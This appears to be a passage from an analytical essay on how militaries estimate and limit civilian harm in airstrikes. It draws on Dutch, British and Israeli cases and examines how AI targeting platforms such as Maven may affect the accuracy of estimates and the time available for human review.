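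The first plan used five 500-pound-class bombs. Its rating was "CDE 5 High", which was unacceptable with a cut-off of zero, so the planners had to choose different weapons.

Dutch crews first used the Small Diameter Bomb on 1 May 2015. It is a 250-pound guided bomb designed to limit damage to the surroundings, and in this coalition only the Americans and the Dutch had it. In the seven months before that date, 36 per cent of Dutch weapon uses (166 of 465) were in urban areas. From then until the end of June 2016, 67 per cent were (938 of 1,394). The bomb contributed to this increase, but Islamic State was also retreating into towns at the time. Dutch officers said that the bomb brought them the more difficult targets, and the commission includes Hawija in this shift.

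Choosing different bombs for the Hawija strike lowered the estimate but did not remove the main danger, which was that the explosives being targeted would blow up. The method excludes such secondary explosions. A bomb half the size would have had a smaller blast radius, but the whole store could still have exploded.

The Joint Chiefs' reason for the exclusion, that such explosions are unpredictable, is also weaker than it sounds. The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so ten times as much explosive reaches only about 2.2 times as far. Planners who couldn't tell whether a store held one tonne or ten could still have drawn a circle for each amount and checked which houses lay inside.

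The doctrine expects commanders to make up for what the method leaves out. In the commission's reading, a commander can't rely on the calculation alone and must also use experience and common sense, including when judging the risk of secondary explosions, which was the most important judgment at Hawija.

Dutch F-16s attacked on the night of 2 June 2015. The store blew up, flattening the surrounding neighbourhoods and damaging homes up to five kilometres away, according to The Real News Network (2025). The Dutch government reports at least 70 *burgerslachtoffers*, a word that can cover the injured as well as the dead. The peace organisation PAX, which interviewed 119 civilians affected by the strike and visited the town repeatedly, counts at least 85 deaths.

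Three weeks later, ministers told the Dutch parliament that they knew of no Dutch involvement in civilian casualties in Iraq. The commission found this was incorrect. Parliament didn't get a detailed account until November 2019.

The commission reported in January 2025. One of its main findings, according to Just Security, was that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target, could not verify what the Americans told them and had no military lawyer beside the red card holder. The Netherlands had decided in May 2015 to move its legal adviser to Qatar, but the adviser arrived at the end of June, after the strike. The commission also concluded that senior officials had withheld important information, according to PAX's *Committee Sorgdrager*.

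The pilot could not have served as a last check either. Jeanine Hennis, then defence minister, had told MPs that the pilot could have aborted the attack if worried about the risks, but the commission rejected this, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). On planned missions like this one, crews release their weapons from kilometres away, too far to see whether civilians are near the target. They can steer a laser-guided bomb away at the last moment, as a Dutch pilot did in October 2014 when two unknown vehicles appeared, but they can't redirect a GPS-guided one.

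Two months after the report, the defence ministry found video that a Dutch F-16 had taken on the morning after the strike. The Dutch government's *Reactie Commissie Sorgdrager F-16 videobeelden Hawija* (2025) says the commission watched it and sharpened its conclusions. Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised in Kirkuk in January 2026 for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence". That description is only partly right, because the analysts had correctly identified a bomb factory and the CIA had warned about the neighbours, but people handled that information badly.

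Dutch reliance on American analysis caused problems again in Mosul, where a Dutch strike hit a building that Islamic State fighters had apparently left. Two families were moving out at the time, and nobody in the building survived. US Central Command had made the collateral damage estimate seven weeks earlier. Just Security reports that this was within the coalition's time limit. The Dutch government's official inquiry, *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), recommends that planners consider how much time has passed since the last intelligence update. It also recommends that future allies tell the Netherlands immediately when they receive a report that a Dutch strike may have harmed civilians.

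### Britain's count of one

British ministers described their standard in the same campaign as zero expected civilian casualties. This policy was stricter than the law and applied to the casualties planners expected. Britain officially counts one civilian killed by its strikes in Iraq and Syria, a person on a motorbike who crossed into the target area at the last moment in March 2018.

That number is hard to believe. At the rate the coalition admitted for Iraq, about six in every thousand strikes would have killed civilians, and Khan and Gopal's survey suggests that rate was far too low. The Royal Air Force carried out well over a thousand strikes. British rules may have been stricter than most, which would lower the expected number. But Airwars has linked British strikes to further deaths. The defence ministry usually answers that it has seen no evidence of them, which is a weak defence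 because British forces mostly watched from the air. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

To strike much faster, Britain has a £1 billion plan, the Digital Targeting Web, to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* describes the web as a broad concept for joining up existing capabilities, not a single system. The army's Project ASGARD is one part of it. According to *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, a reporter at a briefing learned that the ASGARD prototype included AI-powered fire control and "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools".

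People are still supposed to decide whether to strike. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology gives a hypothetical example in which drones approach a British base on an island. Data flows automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat and send a jet to shoot the drones down. This is among the easiest targeting decisions, since the threat is obvious and few civilians are at risk. A command post beside an apartment block would be a better test of human judgment.

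The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) gives companies and developers the principle "Assume automation; prove trust". It asks for machine-speed operations, rules written into the software ("policy-as-code"), and audit trails that nobody can alter. Such records would have helped the Hawija commission, which found few documents about the collateral damage estimate. Policy-as-code works much better for rules about who may approve a strike than for judging whether the harm is excessive.

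People in British defence disagree about how much all this will change. UK Defence Journal describes a 2026 report in which one senior policymaker called modern targeting policy "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. The same report warns that goals such as a set number of targets in a set time risk cutting out human judgment, which seems more important. A red card holder who worked 16 hours a day in 2015 had little time to question a file, and a faster system would send more files.

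### Limits without an estimate

Some forces have protected civilians by restricting weapons instead of calculating casualties. Bagshaw's UN study *Reducing the humanitarian impact of the use of explosive weapons* describes how the NATO-led force in Afghanistan told its commanders to use the least destructive force needed to achieve their purpose. The African Union's mission in Somalia limited the use of mortars and other indirect fire in populated areas. Both had concluded that they could lose public support by killing civilians, even lawfully. A rule like the one in Somalia is cruder than an estimate and may sometimes rule out a strike that would have harmed nobody, but it still works when no one knows who is in the buildings.

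Russia and China appear to have published nothing comparable to the American, French or EU documents. They may have internal procedures, but outsiders can't compare a Russian strike with Russia's own rules the way the Dutch commission could compare the Hawija strike with American rules.

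## How Israel estimates and limits civilian harm

Israel doesn't appear to have published its estimation method, but auditors, judges, officers and reporters have described parts of it. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) calls expected civilian harm *nezek agavi*, Hebrew for collateral damage, which soldiers shorten to "naza". Nearly all the public figures for how much civilian harm commanders could accept come from anonymous sources, and the IDF disputes several of these figures.

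### Practice before October 2023

*Operation "Protective Edge"* (2018), the State Comptroller of Israel's audit of the 2014 Gaza war, describes a General Staff directive that ranks the approvals needed to open fire by type of target. The directive also covers weapons, safety distances and sensitive sites.

A branch of the military lawyers' corps advises on the laws of war during planning and combat. The Comptroller found that lawyers had advised ministers and generals continuously in 2014, but that their work with the divisions in combat needed "considerable improvement". Officers had to report unintended harm to civilians only if it was extensive. An analyst who estimated no civilian deaths from a strike that killed two might therefore never have learned of the error.

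In *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim* (Eichner, 2026), a reserve colonel known as A., a fighter pilot who has flown in thousands of strikes, describes the chain of decisions behind a strike. Intelligence staff propose and verify a target, others review it, and a senior officer generally authorises the final plan. The pilot may still delay the attack, change the size of the bomb or ask for a "roof knock", a small projectile that warns people to leave. A. says he also weighs the operational gain against the risk to civilians just before release. That is more judgment than the Dutch commission thought a pilot could exercise at Hawija, though A. was describing how the system should work.

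The best source for the numbers is a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024). The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. They report that in earlier Gaza wars, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. The limit was sometimes five civilians and rarely ten or more, although the actual toll was sometimes much higher.

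The precautions could save civilians, but they could also let the target escape. In August 2014 the IDF attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His brother Suleiman told the Times that officers first telephoned two neighbours and then dropped a roof knock. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. A commander who wants to kill one particular person may therefore not want to give any warning.

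### The 2006 judgment

Israel's Supreme Court had already considered such attacks in *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, decided in December 2006. The petitioners wanted the court to ban the targeted killing of suspected militants. The judges instead ruled that the lawfulness of each killing must be decided case by case, and set conditions. The military must have well-founded information about the target, arrest them instead if feasible, and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians nearby. After an attack, someone independent must investigate whether the military targeted the right person and the circumstances of the attack.

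Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, illustrated proportionality with a sniper firing from a porch. In his view, shooting back is proportionate even if it harms a neighbour or a passer-by, but bombing the building from the air and harming scores of residents is not. He gave no number for the cases in between. The required investigation could have helped with those by recording what planners expected and what happened.

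### The order of 7 October

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies attacked southern Israel, killing up to 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. that day Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The order also added the lowest-ranking fighters to the list of targets, and the IDF could now attack them at home among relatives and neighbours. The reporters checked the orders with officers who knew their contents.

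Israeli protocol has four levels of risk, which allow at most zero, five, ten and twenty civilian deaths. The order made twenty the standard limit. Abraham (2024) reported similar limits in *‘Lavender’*, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call eight months before the Times investigation. Abraham describes Lavender, a database of suspected militants, as an AI system that marked tens of thousands of people.

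| Period | Target | Civilians at risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gaza wars | Various | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Officers, in Kingsley |
| From 7 October 2023 | Fighters of any rank and many military sites | Up to 20 on a mid-ranking officer's authority | Order, in Kingsley |
| First weeks of the war | Junior operatives marked by Lavender | Up to 15 or 20 | Two anonymous sources, in Abraham |
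| First weeks of the war | Battalion or brigade commanders | Over 100 on several occasions | Anonymous sources, in Abraham |
| From 5 November 2023 | Low-ranking fighters posing no imminent threat to troops | Special permission above 10 | Order, in Kingsley |
| By late January 2024 | Nearly all except the most senior commanders | Special permission above 10 | Kingsley |

The IDF acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after the attack. The IDF (2025) denied that officers had received a sweeping authority to endanger 20 people. It says that commanders must assess proportionality for every strike and that the thresholds only determine who may approve it. The IDF (2024) had earlier said that such regulations restrict commanders more than the law does.

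Geoffrey Corn makes this argument about the American cut-off, and it may well describe the rules correctly. A written duty to assess each strike is compatible with an order that lets an officer approve 20 expected deaths. But the IDF's replies are mostly about what its directives require, while the officers were also describing what they and their colleagues did under pressure.

A single limit of 20 for so many kinds of target also can't reflect the military value of each one. According to Kingsley, the list included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. An officer who weighed each case would rarely have accepted 20 expected deaths for a lookout.

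An order of 8 October also limited the daily total, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, or 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each. Military officials called this a precaution to restrain the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, the legal scholar whose formula discounts harm and advantage by their probability, told the Times that officers might have read it as a quota. His concern was reasonable, but a daily total at least requires someone to add up the expected harm, which the American cut-off never required. The military leadership removed the limit on 10 October.

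That evening an Israeli jet attacked al-Najjar again, at his siblings' home. This time the military gave no warning, because the new rules had made roof knocks optional. The bomb weighed about a ton and flattened the three-storey building. His brother says it killed al-Najjar and 20 members of the family, including a two-month-old baby. The IDF confirmed that it had been targeting a member of Islamic Jihad but gave no further details, so nobody outside the IDF knows what estimate the officers had.

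### Counting people by their phones

An officer with a limit of 20 needs to know how many people are in the building. In the most careful version of the estimate, officers hacked the target's phone to hear who was nearby, or traced the phones of the building's other known residents. Tracing could take more than an hour. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley and the other reporters that intelligence officers routinely used a simpler model instead:

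1. Divide Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size.
2. Use signals from phone towers to estimate how many phones are working in each sector.
3. Compare phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remain.
4. Look up how many people lived in the target building before the war.
5. Assume that they left at the same rate as everyone else in the sector.

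In its simplest form, the calculation is:

people in the building = prewar residents × (phones working now ÷ phones working before the war)

If a sector had 2,000 working phones before the war and has 200 now, the model implies that 10 per cent of the residents remain, so a building that housed 40 people should contain four. This is a reasonable first guess. A fixed density table like the American one, used alone, would still give a figure of 40 after most of the neighbourhood had fled.

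The guess is wrong if phones stop working, as they often did in Gaza, where power and networks kept failing. If half the residents have stayed but four-fifths of their phones no longer work, the towers again detect 200 phones out of 2,000. The model then calculates that 90 per cent of people have left, when only 50 per cent have. Tower signals can also place a phone in the wrong sector.

Sheltering together causes a different error, which better phone data wouldn't fix. For example, a sector might have ten houses, each with 16 residents before the war. If 108 of the 160 people leave and the other 52 gather in one house, the model correctly estimates that 32.5 per cent remain and assigns 5.2 people to each house. The total for the sector is right, but nine houses are empty, and an officer who bombs the occupied one would expect to hit about five people instead of 52.

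Sixteen members of the Malaka family lived in a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City before the war, and dozens of relatives joined them after it began. On 16 November 2023, an Israeli strike hit the house with 52 people inside. The IDF says the strike was aimed at a tunnel. Two surviving brothers, Hazem and Nidal, count at least 42 dead, and they drew reporters a family tree with the names.

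The estimate for that strike isn't public, but the neighbourhood had largely emptied. If 10 per cent of its residents remained, the formula would have given 1.6 people. Even if nobody had left, it would have given 16, less than a third of the true number. Tracing the residents' phones might not have helped, because reception had failed across Gaza several hours earlier.

Estimates also went out of date. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November, aircraft targeted a money changer seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

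In its reply, the IDF does not deny using evacuation rates for whole neighbourhoods. It calls the criticism partial and flawed because the IDF also used measures such as visual surveillance and careful timing where it could. It says its methods "have had high accuracy rates" but gives no figures. An estimate that is accurate for a whole neighbourhood could still be wrong for a single house, as in the ten-house example. Eleven officers told the Times that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead, which would leave the IDF with little to test its estimates against.

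The IDF accepts that officers sometimes lacked the time or resources for closer checks, and argues that the law requires only what is feasible. It said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. If tracing the phones took two hours per target, it would have required about 860 hours of work a day, or roughly 70 people on twelve-hour shifts. Hundreds of intelligence officers were already looking for targets. This rough calculation ignores training and network failures, but it suggests that the shortage resulted partly from how the IDF chose to use those officers.

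Air force analysts urged colleagues in November and December to use more drone surveillance, according to internal assessments that the reporters describe. Senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis that the model was producing badly wrong estimates. The assessments record little or no action for at least several weeks.

### The Jabalia strike

In late October 2023 Israeli aircraft bombed Jabalia, in northern Gaza, to kill Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. Airwars estimates that the attack killed at least 125 other people. Two weeks later, *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023) concluded that the IDF's tolerance for civilian casualties was "multiples greater" than that of the United States in its war against Islamic State.

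A death toll alone can't establish how much civilian harm the planners expected, because the tunnels under Jabalia, for instance, might have collapsed in a way they hadn't foreseen. The Times later reported that, according to four officers involved in choosing targets, commanders had occasionally approved strikes expected to endanger more than 100 civilians. Three of the officers named Biari as a target of one such strike.

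If they are right, the expected harm was over three times the American cut-off of 30 that Peter Gersten associated with Osama bin Laden. But strikes like Jabalia also needed approval from senior generals or sometimes politicians, so it is fairer to compare the limits on what lower commanders could approve alone. The American limit was usually zero in the early years of the campaign against Islamic State, and the Israeli limit in Gaza in October 2023 was 20. The American figure includes injuries, whereas the Israeli levels reportedly refer to deaths, so the real difference may be wider. This comparison also supports Lattimer's conclusion.

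The IDF says it never authorised an attack "that only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander" when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. It adds that it did attack senior figures who were with other fighters at important military sites, even though multiple casualties were possible. If Jabalia was one of those attacks, the denial and the officers' account could both be true. The dispute would then be about whether to count the military advantage as one commander or as a commander, his men and a tunnel complex, and a better estimate of civilian harm couldn't resolve that.

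Barak's sniper example doesn't resolve it either, because a senior commander is a more valuable target. But a court that considered scores of casualties excessive for killing a sniper would presumably want a detailed account of what killing Biari was expected to achieve.

### New testimony and few rulings

*NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, renewed the argument over the limits in September 2026. They interviewed 24 Israeli intelligence officers and soldiers as confidential sources, according to Screen Daily. One describes fixed limits of 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. The film also includes a claim that commanders approved a strike expected to kill 500 people.

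Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the IDF called the claim "completely false". Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (2026) carries a longer response, in which the IDF says its binding directives never automatically authorised any fixed number of civilian deaths. The IDF also says that Lavender only assists analysts and is not a list of approved targets, and that intelligence staff see only the early stages of planning.

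That last objection is fair about who finally approved a strike, but weaker about the estimates, because intelligence officers assessed how many civilians were in a building. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* (2026) also reports that the IDF sometimes sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, but never intends it to lead to automatic approval. There is now little doubt that the IDF has set numerical limits. The limit of about 20 has the best support, from orders that the Times checked as well as from Abraham's sources. The film is not fully independent of the 2024 article, because Abraham worked on both. The figure of 500 remains an anonymous allegation that the IDF flatly denies.

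In October, four more witnesses, all members of military intelligence, told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that wider targeting rules had allowed strikes with many civilian casualties, according to the Bosnian daily Oslobođenje (2026). In Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* (2026), a veteran says that nobody can authorise the potential killing of 300 civilians and still claim to have done everything to avoid harming innocent people.

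No Israeli court seems to have ruled on the wartime limits. The Supreme Court's main Gaza judgment of March 2025 concerned relief supplies, as the Lieber Institute's *Israel-Hamas 2025 Symposium* (2025) explains. When the Times published its investigation, the IDF was known to have dismissed two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike on foreign aid workers. Nobody had faced charges. The IDF says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

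Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that examining strikes one at a time hides the scale of the killing. Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000. The IDF replies to this kind of criticism that the law sets no limit on the number of lawful strikes. That is correct, but the total could still reveal inaccurate estimates. The IDF could add up the civilian deaths it predicted for each strike and compare the sum with the best count of civilians killed. If the count were several times the sum, officers would have based their assessments on false figures, however carefully they weighed them.

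### One estimate under different limits

By August 2026 the approval rules had tightened, although the law of proportionality had not changed since October 2023. Army Radio reported that all strikes in Gaza would require the chief of staff's approval, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Gaza strikes to require chief of staff's approval amid policy changes* (2026). Officers told Ben Kimon (2026), in *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'*, that troops could still act against immediate threats. *New Gaza restrictions* (Yehoshua, 2026) reports that military sources linked the restrictions to political directives during negotiations.

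Even if the software and phone data were identical, the same estimate would have been handled differently at different times. An estimate of eight deaths from a strike on an apartment block would have exceeded the usual limits in earlier Gaza wars. On 8 October 2023, a mid-ranking officer could have approved the strike. In August 2026, it would have gone to the chief of staff whatever the estimate.

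A high limit also makes a poor estimate more dangerous. If the formula had estimated that two people were in the Malaka house, a limit of zero would have held the strike for review by someone senior, who might have asked for a drone. Under a limit of 20, no one would have had a reason to check that estimate, even if it was ten times too low.

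## When AI targeting platforms supply the estimate

In Gaza, Israeli officers used one system to mark suspected militants and a separate model to estimate how many people were in a building. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, lets users do most targeting work on one screen. It is an AI decision-support system, software that combines data and suggests targets or weapons to the people who decide. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the programme, told Tech Policy Press that every US combatant command now uses it.

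In the older American procedure, one person found the target and a second, the estimate analyst, looked at the site for a different reason. If one platform finds the command post, suggests the bomb and supplies the estimate, that second look may disappear.

### From sensor to strike

Project Maven began in 2017, when the military was recording far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on it until employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of the current platform. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes an earlier version that an army corps developed through exercises. *Target Workbench* (2023) is a Palantir brochure for software that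 manages target files.

The table separates what these accounts document from what only press reports describe. The last column lists what doesn't appear to be public.

| Step | Documented | Only reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in | Software combines drone, satellite, radar and other feeds on one map | | How often staff update files on fixed targets |
| Detection | Computer vision marks possible targets, and analysts check the labels | Early models did badly in new terrain | Current error rates |
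| Target file | Software attaches intelligence and required approvals to each target | The platform lists targets and ranks them by strategic importance | How it calculates the ranking |
| Weapon pairing | Software proposes and ranks aircraft and other weapons | A tool also matches ordnance to targets | Whether civilian harm affects the ranking |
| Estimate | Software can link to no-strike lists | Palantir offers a search for civilian sites near a target | Whether Maven calculates casualties |
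| Approval | Software sends the request up the chain, and a person decides | Software can pass an approved target straight to an aircraft | How long approvers spend on each target |
| Assessment | Software stores damage assessments | The platform reviews damage reports | Whether anyone compares them with the estimates |

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* mentions the ranking by strategic importance in its description of Maven combined with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A commander can't learn from such a ranking, or from the priorities on an ordinary target list, how much more one target matters than another.

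In the Pentagon's demonstrations, users compare the available aircraft by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds that the AI Asset Tasking Recommender considers which ordnance suits the target. CSIS's list of factors doesn't include expected civilian harm, though it gives only examples. US doctrine calls for an estimate for each weapon, but if the software ranks the nearest jet and its 500-pound bomb first, hurried staff may estimate the harm from that option alone and never consider a drone with a smaller missile that is twenty minutes away.

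Once a person has approved the target, very little may remain to be done. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan describes a Palantir representative's example in which the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to release the missile. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, said that a human remains in the loop and that the military can choose, within legal bounds, how far to automate targeting.

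Maven could make it easier to check estimates after a strike. Defense One (2026) lists damage assessment among Maven's components. A platform that held both the estimate and the later assessment could compare them for every strike, which the US military has struggled to do by hand. None of these accounts describes Maven making this comparison.

### Does Maven make the estimate?

No official statement appears to confirm or rule out that Maven calculates collateral damage. Neither CSIS nor Palantir's brochure mentions collateral damage estimation, although the brochure covers approvals, weapon pairing, no-strike lists and damage assessment. The Pentagon still maintains DCiDE, its conventional estimation program. Analysts probably either run it alongside Maven or view its results in Maven. Palantir says Maven can take in results from other companies' software, so connecting the two should be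 technically possible.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a more modest tool that Palantir has shown publicly. The "collateral concern check" searches a circle around a proposed target for civilian sites. The user chooses the radius, how often to run the check and which lists to search, but the global no-strike list is always included.

This check covers part of level 1 of the American method, where the analyst looks for anything civilian nearby. It can find a clinic 200 metres from the command post if the clinic is on a list, but it won't find the apartment block next door unless someone has added housing data. It also doesn't predict how many residents a bomb would hurt. An empty result means only that the chosen lists have no entry inside the chosen circle, but an officer in a hurry could easily take it to mean that nobody lives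 there.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose detection software marks a family of twelve's home as a command post because the house has a radio mast and vans keep stopping outside. The label goes into the target file, and the weapon-pairing tool suggests a weapon suited to a command post. The collateral damage estimate treats everyone in the house as a fighter and counts only two civilians, who live next door.

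The commander now has an identified target, a suitable weapon and an estimate of two casualties. All three depend on the first label, though they look like separate findings. If the bomb would hurt everyone in the house, the estimate should have been fourteen.

People can make this mistake without AI, as American staff did with Basim Razzo's house in Mosul. But more people used to handle the information. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them. Someone who had to outline the house on a fresh image might have noticed children's clothes on the washing line. Commanders could keep that chance to catch an error by having the analyst who prepares the estimate study the images before seeing the software's label.

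Detection has gone wrong in the past. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Manson's book as reporting that the first Maven models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. CSIS writes that the platform has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises.

A software mistake can also reduce the time people have to find it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* tells a fictional story in which software translates an intercepted text message as "launching soon". The phrase triggers an emergency procedure that gives an analyst only three minutes to review the evidence against a suspect. The analyst skips some of it and accepts the software's score. Airwars wrote the story as a warning, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. But the danger is plausible, because the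 translation that most needs checking also causes the rush.

Even a correct detection can lead to a bad decision. During the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat is right, the commander was wrong about who was in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

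### Minutes per target

Probasco writes that in exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Sandboxx reports that Maven can already nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, but people still have to decide what to do with them.

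The table shows how much time 20 reviewers would have if each target needed only one of them:

| Pace | Reviewers' time | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets a day | 20 people × 12 hours | 144 minutes |
| 1,000 targets a day | 20 people × 12 hours | 14.4 minutes |
| 1,000 targets an hour | 20 people × 1 hour | 1.2 minutes |

The middle row is close to the pace of the 2026 war in Iran, where the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before. With a staff of 20 and three reviewers per target, each reviewer would have less than five minutes per target, which is less time than a single run of Bugsplat took in 2003. The real staff was surely larger, though, and planners had probably prepared many of the Iranian targets long before the war.

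According to CSIS, Project Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour. Figures from Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, support this view. He recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took 100 minutes got three minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, the analyst could handle ten targets in the same 100 minutes and spend ten minutes analysing each.

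The commander gains much less, because deciding whether eight casualties are too many doesn't involve collecting data. A commander who approved 1,000 strikes in a 16-hour day would have 58 seconds for each. The commander would have to delegate the decisions to more junior officers or settle them in advance for whole classes of targets.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The only published attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival seems to be a study by Airwars and The Intercept from November 2026. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, counts alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson, Maven arrived at an airbase there. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

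| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

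The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a difference of that size could easily appear even if the risk per strike had stayed the same.

The counts are also uncertain. When Airwars launched its Somalia archive in 2020, it listed 61 events in which US forces had allegedly harmed civilians. Only 31 had either confirmation from the US military's Africa Command or at least two credible sources, according to The Intercept (2020).

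The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, which is a bigger problem for any claim about cause. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one without any new software.

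Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and fairly concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. The study doesn't show that Maven increased harm either, because deaths might have risen even further without it. To separate the software's effect from that of the rules, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The study also doesn't test automated estimates, because the Maven that arrived in 2017 was a computer vision system for finding objects in video.

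### Iran and the school in Minab

In the first 100 hours of the 2026 campaign, the United States and Israel said they had hit more targets in Iran than the coalition against Islamic State had hit in its first six months, according to an Airwars comparison cited in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. The article also reports that the United States may not be recording whether individual strikes used AI. If so, even the Pentagon might be unable to tell later whether strikes that used AI harmed more or fewer civilians than other strikes.

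Before midday on 28 February 2026, an attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Human Rights Watch (2026) places the school on the edge of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Iranian authorities say more than 165 people died, most of them students. A week later, neither the United States nor Israel had claimed responsibility. Israel's military said it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area, and Newswav refers to growing evidence that the United States was responsible.

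*When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) analyses the attack as an intelligence failure, which could mean several things. The data might have been out of date, for instance if a building that once belonged to the compound had become a school and nobody had updated the file. Someone might have had current information and misread it or failed to pass it on. Or software might have labelled the building wrongly, or failed to match it with a school in its own data. More than one of these could have happened.

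Each problem needs a different remedy. A better detection model doesn't correct an outdated file, and a faster platform lets staff act on more of them in a day. Careful reviewers can't help much if every record they can see repeats the same outdated entry.

Maven was used in the campaign, but that doesn't prove it selected the school. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* suggests only that it may have. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but the developer is an outsider. An independent investigation began in March, and its investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. They had published no results by July, when CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review,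 according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

If planners were aiming at something else in the compound, a collateral damage estimate could have protected the children, because the school would have been a neighbouring building and a daytime estimate should have counted its pupils. If the file listed the school itself as a military target, the estimate would probably have left the pupils out.

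### Could AI reduce the harm?

Many of the worst strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan happened because nobody had noticed civilians, and software can monitor a whole image without fatigue. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (CNA, 2022), Lewis and Ilachinski proposed two kinds of alert. One would warn the crew when more people appeared near a target, since a crew concentrating on the target may miss them. The other would warn of changes since staff made the collateral damage estimate.

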